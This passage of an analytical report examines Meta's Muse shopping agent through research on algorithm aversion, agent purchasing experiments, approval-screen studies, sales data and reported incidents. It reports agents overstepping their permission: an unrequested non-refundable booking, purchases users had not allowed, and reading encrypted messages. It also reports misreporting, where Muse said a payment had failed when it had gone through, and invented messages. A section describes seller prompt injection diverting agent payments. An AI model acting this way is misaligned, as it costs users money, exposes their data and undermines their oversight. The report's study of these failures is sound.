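Statistical formulas usually predict outcomes more accurately than people do, yet people often rely on human judgement. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (*Algorithm Aversion*, 2015) ran five experiments to find out why. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory played admissions officers at a business school and predicted how well real students had done. They also chose whether their own predictions or a statistical model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

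Before choosing, some participants saw 15 of the model's predictions next to the correct answers. This made them less likely to bet on the model, although the model was more accurate than people in all five experiments. Even participants who had seen it outperform a human forecaster were less likely to choose it than those who had seen none of its predictions. Seeing a person make larger errors did not significantly reduce participants' reliance on that person. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey called this reluctance to use the model algorithm aversion.

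If shoppers react the same way, a customer could stop using Muse after it buys one raincoat that doesn't fit, even if they have made the same mistake several times themselves. But the participants learned exactly how wrong each prediction was, and shoppers often don't get such exact feedback. They will notice if a coat doesn't fit, but may never find out that another shop had it for less.

People don't avoid algorithms in general. In the 2015 experiments, most participants who knew nothing about the model's record chose to rely on it. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found in six experiments that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Those participants were taking advice, whereas Dietvorst's had to let the model's predictions stand. Similarly, in the surveys, many more people wanted an agent's advice than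 wanted it to buy for them.

People can be much more willing to rely on an algorithm when they keep a little control over its output. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports an experiment in which 288 people predicted how high school students had ranked in a maths test, for a bonus of up to $5. The researchers told them that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose to use the model when they had to accept all its predictions, compared with 76% when they could move each prediction by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule half of them.

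Muse's approval step most resembles the option to overrule, since a user can reject any purchase. It could therefore win over many people who would refuse an agent that paid without asking. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists a desire for agency among several causes of the aversion, and an approval step gives people some agency.

However, the amount of control hardly mattered as long as people had some. In a second experiment with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its estimates, compared with 71% when they could adjust them by 10 percentiles and 68% when they could adjust them by only two. Two percentiles is very little for a model that is typically off by 17.5. An approval step might therefore reassure people even if it rarely stopped a bad purchase.

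### When people let an agent buy

More recent experiments deal with shopping directly. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) asked 15 people to play shoppers with given tastes and budgets. For each item of clothing or hotel room, participants decided whether an agent should leave it, ask first or buy it automatically. The researchers started with an ideal purchase and changed details such as the price, the returns policy or the evidence that the product met the shopper's needs.

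In the ideal case, the item suited the shopper's taste, the price was normal and the shopper could return it. Participants allowed an automatic purchase in 26 of 63 judgements (41%), and in 33 of the other 37 they only wanted the agent to ask first. The 41% is well above the 24% in Consumer Reports' survey who were comfortable with automatic routine purchases, perhaps because participants could see exactly what the agent would buy. Participants were also spending imaginary money, and most came from the researchers' own network.

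Across all the cases, participants allowed automatic purchases 50% of the time for hotels and 25% of the time for clothes. A hotel booking usually costs more than a shirt, so this is surprising if people mainly worry about how much they are spending.

The participants disagreed a lot with one another, but each was fairly consistent. Given 30 to 40 of one person's answers, a simple statistical model could typically predict with 79% accuracy whether that person would allow an automatic purchase in a new case. Predictions based on other people's answers were much less accurate. A single rule about when to ask for approval will therefore annoy some users and alarm others.

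*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each considered nine tasks, one picked at random from each of nine areas of life. They were more willing to delegate travel and communication than health or work. People who expected an agent to save them money wanted more automation, while those who thought they would lose fulfilment from a task wanted less.

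Once Wheeler and colleagues accounted for other factors, privacy concerns did not predict how much automation people wanted. This is some evidence against Hogan Lovells' view that privacy explains the reluctance to use shopping agents. But the study randomised only the tasks, not people's concerns, so it can't show whether those concerns affect how much automation people want.

Some people might prefer to set rules in advance instead of answering a request for each purchase. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this approach with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. One group of 35 first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private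 information.

They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Most evidently wanted to decide case by case, even when they could have avoided the interruptions. None of these three studies involved a real purchase, so people might be stricter with their own money, or more relaxed once they had enjoyed not having to shop.

### How well AI agents choose

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop with eight products in two rows of four. They asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since superseded, to choose something suitable for a typical person. They randomly shuffled the products and varied their prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and badges to measure the effect of each.

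They summarised a product's appeal to a model as a score, U, and estimated the chance that the model would choose product j as:

chance of choosing j = exp(Uⱼ) ÷ the sum of exp(U) over all eight products

Adding b to a product's score multiplies its odds of being chosen by exp(b). For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge added 1.06 to the score, which multiplied the odds by about 2.9. A product with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9, so the badge would raise its chance to about 24%.

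The table applies the estimates to a product that each model would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from the bottom row to the top | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Gains an "Overall Pick" badge | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| Gains 0.1 of a star in its rating | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Becomes 10% cheaper | 12% | 12% | 12% |
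| Gains a "Sponsored" label | 9% | 8% | 8% |

Being in the top row made a product more attractive to the models than a 10% price cut did. For Claude Sonnet 4, a $30 lamp in the bottom row was about as attractive as the same lamp at $64 in the top row. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. A shop could therefore steer an agent by changing the order of its products, although people also tend to favour products near the top.

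The models also made some simple mistakes. When the products differed only in price and one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. These mistakes would cost a shopper very little, and the models made fewer of them when the price difference was larger.

Sellers could gain from rewording their listings. Allouah and colleagues had another AI rewrite one product's description without inventing features. This raised the product's share of purchases by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying model. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but one raised a phone case's share by 23.6 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), which reports separate consumer-choice experiments, similarly concludes that superficial cues easily sway agents.

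Agents may also have to deal with sellers' agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft, simulated a market in which AI buyers looked for restaurants and building contractors, and AI sellers made them offers. The buyers accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever the third. Even in the contractor test, where it was least biased, GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. If real agents behaved like this, a seller might gain more from answering quickly than from charging less.

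Giving agents more search results made their purchases worse, so an agent that can search for hours will not necessarily find a better product. The researchers measured each customer's gain as the value of getting everything the customer had asked for, minus the price. When they increased the number of search results from three to 100, the total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

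Some sellers in the simulation tried to cheat, for example with fake awards or hidden instructions to the buyer. Hidden instructions often diverted all of GPT-4o's payments to the cheating seller. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every trick, but in some tests it still took the first offer every time.

Shimizu and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the purchases their human participants had judged. They told 16 models to complete each purchase and not to bother the user unless necessary. GPT-5.5 bought in 51% of the cases where a participant had not allowed an automatic purchase. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 42% of them, and the worst models in 87%.

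The instruction pushed the models towards buying, so these figures partly reflect its effect. When the researchers told the models to buy only if certain and otherwise ask, they were often more cautious than the participants. Giving each model a list of when a particular person wanted to be asked reduced unwanted purchases to 17% for GPT-5.5 and 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across all 16 models, however, the lists raised the share of permitted purchases that the models failed to make from 15% to 36%.

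The models followed a clear spending limit much more reliably than they followed the shopper's taste. They almost never bought an item priced above the limit. But when the description said that an item was a poor match for the shopper's taste, they bought it 89% of the time on average, whereas people allowed an automatic purchase in 29% of such cases. A firm price limit may therefore keep Muse from overspending, but not from buying things the user dislikes.

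A second model can catch some of these errors. Shimizu and colleagues used one to check whether the product information answered the shopper's main concern, such as whether a shoe was wide enough. It stopped every purchase when that information was missing or contradictory. With the most permissive instructions, it asked for confirmation about a quarter as often as under a policy of always asking. Muse's Sentinel is also separate from the agent that shops, but Meta describes it as controlling access and permissions, not as checking whether a product suits the shopper.

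None of these experiments tested Muse or its model, Muse Spark, and results for one model are a poor guide to another. When three models chose among the same fitness watches, Claude Sonnet 4 picked a particular Fitbit 45% of the time, while the other two picked it about 25% of the time. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash even switched its bias from the bottom row to the top row. The experiments give good reason to test Muse for these faults, but they can't show how often it has them.

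### How carefully people approve

An approval step stops a bad purchase only if the user notices the problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each from a simulated agent. Half the requests broke the user's instructions, sometimes in ways visible only from earlier steps. For example, an agent might ask to send a file to an approved auditor after filling it with data the user had said not to share.

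The researchers compared four approval screens, with 20 people using each.

| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to explain the consequences | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

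People approved more than half of the bad requests when shown the short description. Better information helped a lot, although the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Participants knew their job was to review requests, and half of them were bad requests. Muse users will presumably see far fewer bad purchases, which could make them less alert, but they also have their own money to lose.

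A more detailed screen also has drawbacks. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 purchases are bad and people behave as they did in the experiment. People shown the short description would approve between five and six of the bad purchases, and people shown the best screen would approve two or three. But those shown the best screen would also reject about 58 more good purchases and spend nearly five more hours reading. With bad purchases this rare, people would probably reject fewer good ones than in the experiment, but they might also miss more bad ones. The extra detail therefore seems most worthwhile for purchases that are expensive or hard to return.

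Yan's participants were also poor at stopping an agent from acting outside the user's request. In the group that set rules, 148 of 245 such actions went ahead, 133 of them with a participant's approval. A group that had to approve each action blocked about 20 percentage points more, but roughly 40% still went ahead. Automatic review by an AI model blocked 14.5 points more than the rules did. On this evidence, a second AI could be nearly as good a safeguard as the user, and Muse is probably safer with both.

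People can miss mistakes even when they look at an agent's work in detail. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people reviewed the work of an agent that used a computer for them. Across three tasks, 16 of 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result, including 10 of 12 on the hardest task.

Frequent approval requests make people less careful. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents that handle files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. Someone who buys a few things a week through Muse will get far fewer prompts.

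Fewer confirmation requests could help if the agent is reliable. Participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) were content with fewer confirmations when an agent was accurate, and one said that if every step needed checking, "I'd rather do it myself". An approval screen that also showed the agent's second choice and its price would help people notice some of the biases that Allouah and colleagues found.

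Another problem could arise if Meta ever lets Muse use past approvals to learn when it may buy without asking. Shimizu and colleagues could predict people's limits because the participants had considered each case and stated what they would allow, whereas a user who taps "approve" out of habit would teach Muse that it may do more than the user wants.

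## What Muse's users have bought

Unlike the people in the shopping experiments, who made pretend purchases, Muse's users spend their own money, and some of the companies that handle their orders have published figures. By late November 2026, Muse was placing about half of the orders that one fraud-prevention company traced to AI agents. But agents of all kinds placed less than 1% of American orders on Black Friday and Cyber Monday, and perhaps as few as one in several thousand.

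### How many people use Muse

Two weeks after its launch, Muse topped Apple's App Store, ahead of ChatGPT, according to CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* (2026). The market research company Sensor Tower counted more than 10 million downloads in the United States and Canada in the first 35 days, according to PYMNTS's *Meta’s Muse Reaches 10 Million Downloads Faster Than ChatGPT* (2026).

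Meta gave its own figures on a call with analysts about its quarterly results on 21 October. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the two countries had set up Muse and that a quarter of them used it daily (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Meta also said on the call that shopping was the most common use (Osmonbekov, 2026; Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta says shopping is Muse’s primary use case*).

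Growth then seems to have slowed for a while. Muse gained its first 10 million users in 43 days, but 19 days later it had only passed 11 million. Both figures are rounded down, so Muse could have added nearly two million users in those 19 days, but even that would be less than half the earlier daily rate.

According to *Meta's Muse Won Black Friday* (Faisal, 2026), Muse had passed 20 million downloads by 30 November and was again the top free app in the United States. The number of users may differ, because some people download an app and never set it up, or install it on two devices, while others use Muse only on the web or in WhatsApp. The total is also hard to compare with Meta's earlier figures, which covered only North America, because Muse opened to British users in November.

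A quarter of 10 million is 2.5 million daily users, which is a lot for a six-week-old product. However, most of them were still new to it, and people often try an app every day for a few weeks before losing interest. Meta does not appear to have published a later figure for daily use or said how many of September's users were still active in November.

### How much they spend

Zuckerberg said the average purchase through Muse was over $200. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a page of Black Friday and Cyber Monday data from Forter, supports this. Forter checks online shops' orders for fraud, and it found that Muse orders averaged $229 between 1 September and 29 November. Purchases that people made directly during the holiday season averaged $98.

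The typical order is a good deal smaller than the average. Forter gives a breakdown by size for all agents, whose orders averaged $237 over the same three months:

| Size of order | Share of agent orders |
|---|---|
| Under $50 | 26% |
| $50–$200 | 46% |
| $200–$500 | 18% |
| $500–$1,000 | 6% |
| Over $1,000 | 4% |

72% of orders were below $200, and the median was probably a little over $100. The 10% of orders above $500 pull up the average. Even if each was at the bottom of its price range, they would contribute $70 of the $237 average (0.06 × $500 + 0.04 × $1,000), or nearly 30% of all the money agents spent.

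Many of these large orders are presumably for travel, which averaged $509. Stripe's data also show high spending on travel. FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026) reports that flights, travel and accommodation made up over 40% of spending through agents in early and mid-November. Retail overtook travel on Black Friday, with 63% of spending, and made up 52% on Cyber Monday.

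But travel can't be the whole explanation, because agents' orders for physical goods averaged $249, still two and a half times the $98 average for direct purchases. People may not bother to ask an agent for a $6 pack of batteries they can buy themselves in a minute. The mix of shops may also differ, since the $98 average includes shops where hardly anyone uses an agent.

These amounts are consistent with YouGov's survey, in which most of the likely users would not let an agent spend more than $100 without authorisation. Muse's users approve each purchase, so they can agree to a $400 flight without trusting Muse to buy one on its own.

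An average also can't show how many people bought something. Zuckerberg's figure is consistent with 1% of Muse's first 10 million users each making one $200 purchase, for a total of $20 million, or with half of them doing so, for a total of $1 billion.

### Muse's share of agents' orders

Muse has a clear lead among the AI agents that place orders. The table gives Forter's figures for the week of 23–29 November and the 90 days ending on 29 November.

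| Agent | Share of agent orders, one week | Share of agent orders, 90 days | Average order, 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | 53% | 47% | $229 |
| Grok | 19% | 15% | $283 |
| ChatGPT | 18% | 25% | $238 |
| Instinct | 6% | 8% | $230 |
| ChatGPT Agent | 2% | 3% | $235 |
| Google | 2% | 2% | $116 |

The 53% covers only orders that an agent completed at shops that use Forter. It leaves out purchases that people made themselves after asking Muse for advice. The shares may be quite different at other shops, such as Amazon, which asked Meta in September to remove it from Muse (James, 2026, *Amazon asks Meta to remove it from the Muse AI agent experience*).

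The 90-day share probably understates Muse's position, because the period began a week before Muse's launch and Forter detected no Muse orders until the week of 21 September. *Meta's Muse Took 51% of AI-Agent Shopping Orders Last Week* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Muse's share was already 51% in the week before Black Friday week, so the holiday sales made little difference to it.

Muse's lead may partly reflect the number of shops where it works, rather than shoppers' preference for it. ChatGPT and Google's agent can check out only at shops that support a particular technical standard, whereas Muse uses a shop's ordinary web pages and so can complete purchases at more shops. The share of agent orders on Forter's network that went through ordinary web pages rose from 15% in the week of 7 September to 80% in the week of 23 November.

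Another company's data put Muse even further ahead. HUMAN Security attributed roughly 70% of agents' activity at online shops to Muse during the peak of Cyber Week, the five days from Thanksgiving to Cyber Monday, according to *Muse Powers 70% Of Agentic Cyber Week Traffic* (Prior, 2026). This figure measures traffic, not orders. Muse's users may browse more per purchase, or Muse may need to open more pages than an agent with a direct connection to the checkout. The two companies also monitor different shops, so the gap between 70% and 53% may not mean much.

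### Agents' share of all orders

Even a large share of agents' orders could be very few orders. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reports that agents placed about one in 6,150 orders (0.016%). It is unclear who counted these orders or which shops the figure covers.

Data from Stripe suggest that it is at least plausible. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday in 2026. Over the same days in 2025, Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds. The agents' orders were about 0.05% of that total, and a slightly smaller share of the 2026 total if it grew.

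To turn a share of spending into a share of orders, one has to allow for agents' larger purchases:

share of orders ≈ share of spending × (average direct order ÷ average agent order)

Forter's holiday-season averages are $98 for direct orders and $218 for agents' orders. These give 0.05% × (98 ÷ 218), or about 0.022%, which is one order in roughly 4,400. If Stripe's total payments had grown by a quarter since 2025, it would be one in 5,600. This is only a rough check because Stripe's average orders may differ from Forter's, but the result is close to Manic's figure.

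*美国黑五消费* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, gives a much higher estimate. It estimates that agents placed 0.4% of online orders, or one in 250, and accounted for 0.2% of spending. But it also gives order sizes almost the same as Forter's, with agents' orders more than twice as large as other orders. At that size, 0.4% of orders should make up about 0.9% of spending. The two percentages may come from different shops than the order sizes, or one of the percentages may be wrong.

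*Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a looser figure from Ndidi Oteh, who runs the consultancy Accenture's marketing arm and co-wrote its survey report. Oteh said agents made less than 1% of American purchases on Black Friday and Cyber Monday. All the other estimates are consistent with that.

Multiplying Muse's 53% share of agent orders by one in 6,150, the share of all orders that agents placed, would not give a reliable estimate of Muse's share of all orders. The 53% covers a week at Forter's shops, while the other figure covers one day at shops that may not use Forter. Muse's share of agent orders could be much higher or lower there.

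Some agent orders may also go undetected. Muse fills in a shop's forms much as a person would, and a shop that doesn't recognise it will count its order as a human one. Stripe can identify some of the orders that shops miss, because it knows when its Link wallet pays on behalf of an agent. But it would probably miss purchases through Shop Pay, Muse's other wallet, and it may miss some at Walmart, where Muse has its own profile. Even if the true total were ten times Stripe's $20 million, agents would have accounted for only about 0.5% of spending.

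### How millions of users can make so few purchases

Stripe's figure also gives a rough idea of how many Muse users bought something over the Black Friday weekend. $20 million would pay for about 92,000 orders at $218 each. Muse had at least 11 million users, so even if it had placed all of those orders, each for a different person, only about 0.8% of its users would have bought anything through Stripe in those four days.

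The real percentage was probably lower, because other agents placed some of the orders and some people bought more than once, though purchases outside Stripe would raise it. If Stripe's average agent order was only $100, the limit would rise to 1.8%. The vast majority of Muse's users still seem to have bought nothing with it on the busiest shopping weekend of the year.

The low number of orders suggests that "shopping" with Muse mostly means searching and comparing, which is also what people in the surveys were most willing to let an AI do. Shopping could still be Muse's most common use, as Zuckerberg claims. Someone who asks Muse to compare headphones is shopping, even if they buy the headphones in a shop the next day, and people can shop with Muse every week but buy only once a month.

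Muse is also small compared with online shopping overall. Americans spent $41.5 billion online from Black Friday through Cyber Monday, according to the daily totals in Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). At $98 an order, that is about 420 million orders. If all 11 million Muse users had each placed one order through it, those would have made up 2.6% of the total.

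A tiny share of orders also doesn't prove that few people are willing to use an agent. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports a survey in which 23% of adults trusted generative AI to handle transactions for them. If a tenth of those people had an agent that could pay, and used it for one purchase in every hundred, agents would place 0.023% of all orders (0.23 × 0.1 × 0.01), which is in line with Stripe's data.

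So the order share could rise a lot without anyone changing their mind about AI, if willing people get an agent and find more uses for it. It could also stay low if they try one and prefer to shop for themselves. Muse's first users are a poor guide to which will happen, since they are probably much keener on agents than most people.

### Shoppers who use AI but pay themselves

Many more people take an AI's advice and then buy things themselves. Adobe, which draws on data from over a trillion visits to American shopping sites, found that visits from AI chat services and browsers on Cyber Monday rose 91% from a year earlier. Adobe counts these visits when a consumer clicks a link, so the figure mostly describes people who go on to shop for themselves.

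Growth has slowed sharply as AI traffic has increased. Adobe also reports a rise of 1,373% over two years, to 14.7 times the level on Cyber Monday 2024. Dividing 14.7 by this year's growth factor of 1.91 gives 7.7, so traffic rose by about 670% in the year to Cyber Monday 2025, compared with 91% this year. *Agentic AI Turned a Corner on Black Friday* (Nawrocki, 2025) reports an increase of over 800% on Black Friday 2025.

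Visitors who came from an AI service on Cyber Monday 2026 were also 72% more likely to buy than other visitors, up from 17% a year earlier. Someone who asks a chatbot which blender to get and then clicks through to it has largely made up their mind, so these figures don't show that AI persuades people to buy.

Salesforce put the rise in AI traffic in the United States at 67%, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026). *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that traffic from AI shopping agents quadrupled in a month at shops that use commercetools software, mainly because of personal agents. The commercetools figure covers agents specifically, but an agent can visit dozens of shops without buying anything.

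The broadest measure is "AI-influenced" sales, which can include any purchase in which AI played a part. Salesforce estimated these at $14.2 billion worldwide on Black Friday 2025, with $3 billion in the United States, according to Slashdot's *AI Helps Drive Record $11.8B in Black Friday Online Spending* (2025). The one-day American figure is 150 times what Stripe's agents spent over four days a year later. Headlines about AI and holiday shopping can therefore seem contradictory when they report different measures.

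### Growth and repeat purchases

Spending through agents is growing very fast from almost nothing. At its peak, spending through agents on Stripe was 115 times its level on 1 September, a week before Muse's launch. Stripe's $20 million averages $5 million a day. If people spent $6 million through agents on the peak day, they spent only about $52,000 on 1 September.

Zuckerberg said that Meta had to work with Stripe to raise credit limits in Muse's first week because volumes were higher than anyone had expected. He did not say what the limits were, and Stripe declined to comment. Demand may well have been strong, but it didn't need to be very large to exceed expectations in such a small market.

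Oteh thinks agents could make 10% of purchases next year. That would be a 600-fold increase from one order in 6,150. Forter recorded 197 times as many agent orders this Cyber Week as in the 2025 holiday season, but growth like that is far easier when hardly anyone uses agents yet.

*AI Agents Had Their Biggest Shopping Day Ever on Black Friday* (Faisal, 2026) reports that spending through agents was 95% higher on Black Friday than on the previous Friday, with 71% more purchases and 49% more shoppers. The average shopper therefore made about 15% more purchases (1.71 ÷ 1.49) and spent about 14% more on each one (1.95 ÷ 1.71). People buy more on Black Friday anyway, so this is only weak evidence that they had come to trust agents more.

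Some evidence suggests that people who buy through an agent do it again. Across the four days, 59% of Stripe's agent shoppers had used an agent before. Stripe's head of economic research, Ernie Tedeschi, told the New York Times that consumers "seem to be coming back".

However, 59% is the share of the weekend's agent buyers who had bought through an agent before, not the share of earlier buyers who returned. Suppose 500,000 people had bought through an agent before the sales, and 100,000 did so over the weekend. If 59,000 of those 100,000 were returning, 88% of the earlier buyers didn't buy through an agent that weekend. Four days is a short time, and many of them may have come back later, but Stripe's percentage doesn't measure that. It also covers all agents, not just Muse.

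Meta could answer most of these questions from its own records. It does not appear to have published any of the following:

- **The share of users who have ever bought something.** This would show whether Muse's purchases come from a broad group or a few enthusiasts.
- **Repeat purchases.** The most useful figure would be the share of first-time buyers who bought again within a month or two, including those whose first order went wrong.
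- **Abandoned approvals.** Users who often reject what Muse proposes may be checking carefully, or Muse may be choosing badly. If they almost never reject anything, they may be approving out of habit.
- **Returns.** If users approved nearly everything and returned little, Muse would probably be choosing well. If they approved nearly everything and returned a lot, the approval step would be catching few of its mistakes.

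## Reported mistakes and who bears the loss

Meta does not appear to have published figures for returns or rejected purchases, so most of what outsiders know about Muse's mistakes comes from individual accounts. In the most worrying one for shoppers, a Meta employee reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. *An extreme privacy violation* (Constantin, 2026) describes this report, which was among more than two dozen internal posts that Reuters reviewed.

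If the employee is right, the approval step failed. Airbnb may already have had the employee's card on file, so Muse could book on the website without asking Stripe's Link wallet for a payment. In that case, only Meta's own checks could have stopped the booking. Muse may instead have treated an earlier permission as covering the booking, or the employee may have approved it and forgotten.

### What Meta's employees reported

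In *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, the original Reuters report, Paul (2026) says many of the posts came from a group where employees flag problems to the team building Muse. Some employees had received messages about orders they hadn't placed or a childcare request they hadn't made. One man was chatting with Muse about fishing weather when it added the balances of two bank accounts. He had never discussed banking with Muse and feared the balances belonged to someone else.

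Muse may have been leaking data between accounts, which would be very serious, or making things up. A Meta engineer told the feedback group in early November that built-in prompts push Muse to start conversations between sessions, and that it seemed to be inventing messages in response. His explanation is more believable because he was writing to colleagues rather than to the press. Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts also said that many of the messages were invented and that Meta had already dealt with the problem. Ma (2026), in *This seems like an extreme privacy violation*, treats this as confirmed, but Reuters could not establish whether the information was real.

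Invented messages can still cost a shopper money. A shopper wrongly told that an order has failed may place it again, and one told that a parcel is on its way may not notice that Muse never placed the order.

Muse did read some real private messages. One employee got a reminder to reply to her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, although she didn't remember giving Muse access to other apps. Reuters reproduced this with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society. On an Android phone, Muse read the messages through its permission to see notifications. On a Mac, it used screenshots and Apple's tools for people with disabilities. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

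Meta replied that Android users must opt in to notification access and that Mac users must confirm it more than once. But another employee had found the Android permission switched on by default. Even users who agreed may not have realised that notification access would let Muse read their encrypted messages.

Meta called the cases "isolated incidents" and told Fortune that its employees use different versions of Muse than the public does. The unrequested booking and the invented messages may therefore be weak evidence of how the public version behaves. Meta's explanation is less convincing for the access to Signal, because people outside the company reproduced it.

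### A hotel room and a keyboard

A reporter for The Information, a technology news site, had trouble with a hotel booking in Muse's first week. It almost cost the reporter $414, according to the headline of Brown's article, *Meta’s Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414*. Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), an AI-written summary in French, gives more detail, but no person checked it before publication.

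According to this summary, the reporter asked Muse to book two nights at a Marriott in Santa Monica. Muse said that the payment had failed and the card had not been charged, but the payment had gone through. Muse also booked the same stay twice, and hotel staff had to cancel one of the bookings. An approval step offers little protection against this kind of mistake, because a user who believes the first payment failed has good reason to approve another.

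The case of Matt Robb, the Toronto seller who was out when his buyer turned up, involved a misunderstanding about permission. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reports that Muse had also agreed a price and given the buyer Robb's address. David Singleton of Meta said he would investigate, and that in similar reports Meta had consistently found that Muse followed instructions and asked for permission correctly.

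Singleton's reply and Robb's complaint can both be true, because Muse may have stayed within the standing permission that EconoTimes described. But the user's permission is a poor defence when they didn't realise how much they had allowed.

### The people behind some phone calls

Muse can phone a business to make an appointment or sort out a bill. In September, Meta expanded a public test of this feature while its employees tested a version in which call-centre workers made some of the calls. *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (Koebler, 2026) reported the arrangement based on internal posts. It was unclear how often a person took over.

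Employees objected to the human callers before Meta could offer them to the public. According to one post, a tester learned only after the call that a person had made it, and was concerned about having shared information that they thought only an AI would handle. Meta told staff that the contractors had been trained extensively to keep data safe. One employee replied that training was not a security mechanism and begged the company to at least give users a choice.

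PYMNTS's *Meta Tests Human Callers for Muse After Merchants Hang Up on AI* (2026) reports that Meta tried human callers because merchants were hanging up on the AI. It cites a Reuters report based on internal posts and a Meta spokesperson. TechSpot's *Meta's Muse AI used human contractors for some calls* (2026) adds that Meta had switched on the test for half its employees, who could opt out, and that one call ended with a racist remark.

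This gives people a reason to ask who else will see the sensitive information they share with Muse, for example when they want it to arrange a doctor's appointment. It doesn't show that Muse handles purchases badly.

### When Muse worked well

Many people have had good experiences with Muse. Eli Tan of the New York Times called it the most useful AI app he had ever used, according to The Week's *Muse* (2026). Tan used it for dozens of everyday tasks, including ordering groceries, and it checked with him before buying anything. It also phoned his dental insurer, waited on hold and transferred him to a representative.

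Reece Rogers of Wired was impressed by how Muse browsed the web, but began to feel that each interaction was an excuse for Meta to collect more data. Tan also noted that he had given Muse access to his bank accounts and email to get the most out of it. ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) describes users who said Muse had cancelled forgotten subscriptions, returned products or negotiated a cheaper internet bill. Surveys about letting AI spend money tend to leave out such financial gains.

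Neither the good nor the bad experiences show how often Muse makes mistakes. If 8% of all Muse's purchases went seriously wrong, a reviewer who made 36 purchases would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no serious problem (0.92³⁶), so even dozens of successes cannot rule out a fairly high error rate.

A few reports of serious mistakes don't show that such mistakes are common. Stripe's figures suggested that agents placed roughly 92,000 orders over the Black Friday weekend. If one in 1,000 went badly wrong, there would be about 92 unhappy customers in four days, more than enough for several articles.

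The accounts are also a selective sample. Meta's feedback group exists to collect problems, journalists are more likely to write about a double booking than a correct one, and people who love a new app like to post about it. Some mistakes go unnoticed, such as when Muse overlooks a cheaper shop.

### Meta's privacy record

Some people may be cautious because of Meta's history rather than anything Muse has done. The technology site tbreak cites the company's 2011 and 2019 settlements with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In 2011, Facebook, as Meta was then called, settled claims that it had told users they could keep information private and then allowed others to see it. In 2019, the FTC imposed a $5 billion penalty after finding that the company had broken the order from the first settlement by deceiving users about their control over their data. Meta and the FTC have since disagreed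 about whether the company is meeting its privacy obligations.

Those cases were about personal information, not stolen cards or unwanted purchases. They are still relevant to Muse because they also involved company systems that allowed more than users thought they had agreed to. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which led to the 2019 penalty, an outside app collected data about its users' Facebook friends, most of whom had never heard of the app.

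Meta promises that Muse doesn't share users' conversations or the data in their virtual machines with Meta's advertising systems. The promise is somewhat credible because the FTC can sue companies for deceiving consumers, but outsiders can't easily check it, and it may cover less than users assume. To measure their advertising, many online shops send Meta records of what their customers buy, and the promise doesn't obviously stop them from reporting purchases that Muse made. Unless users opt out, Meta can also train its AI models on their interactions with Muse.

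### If the goods are faulty

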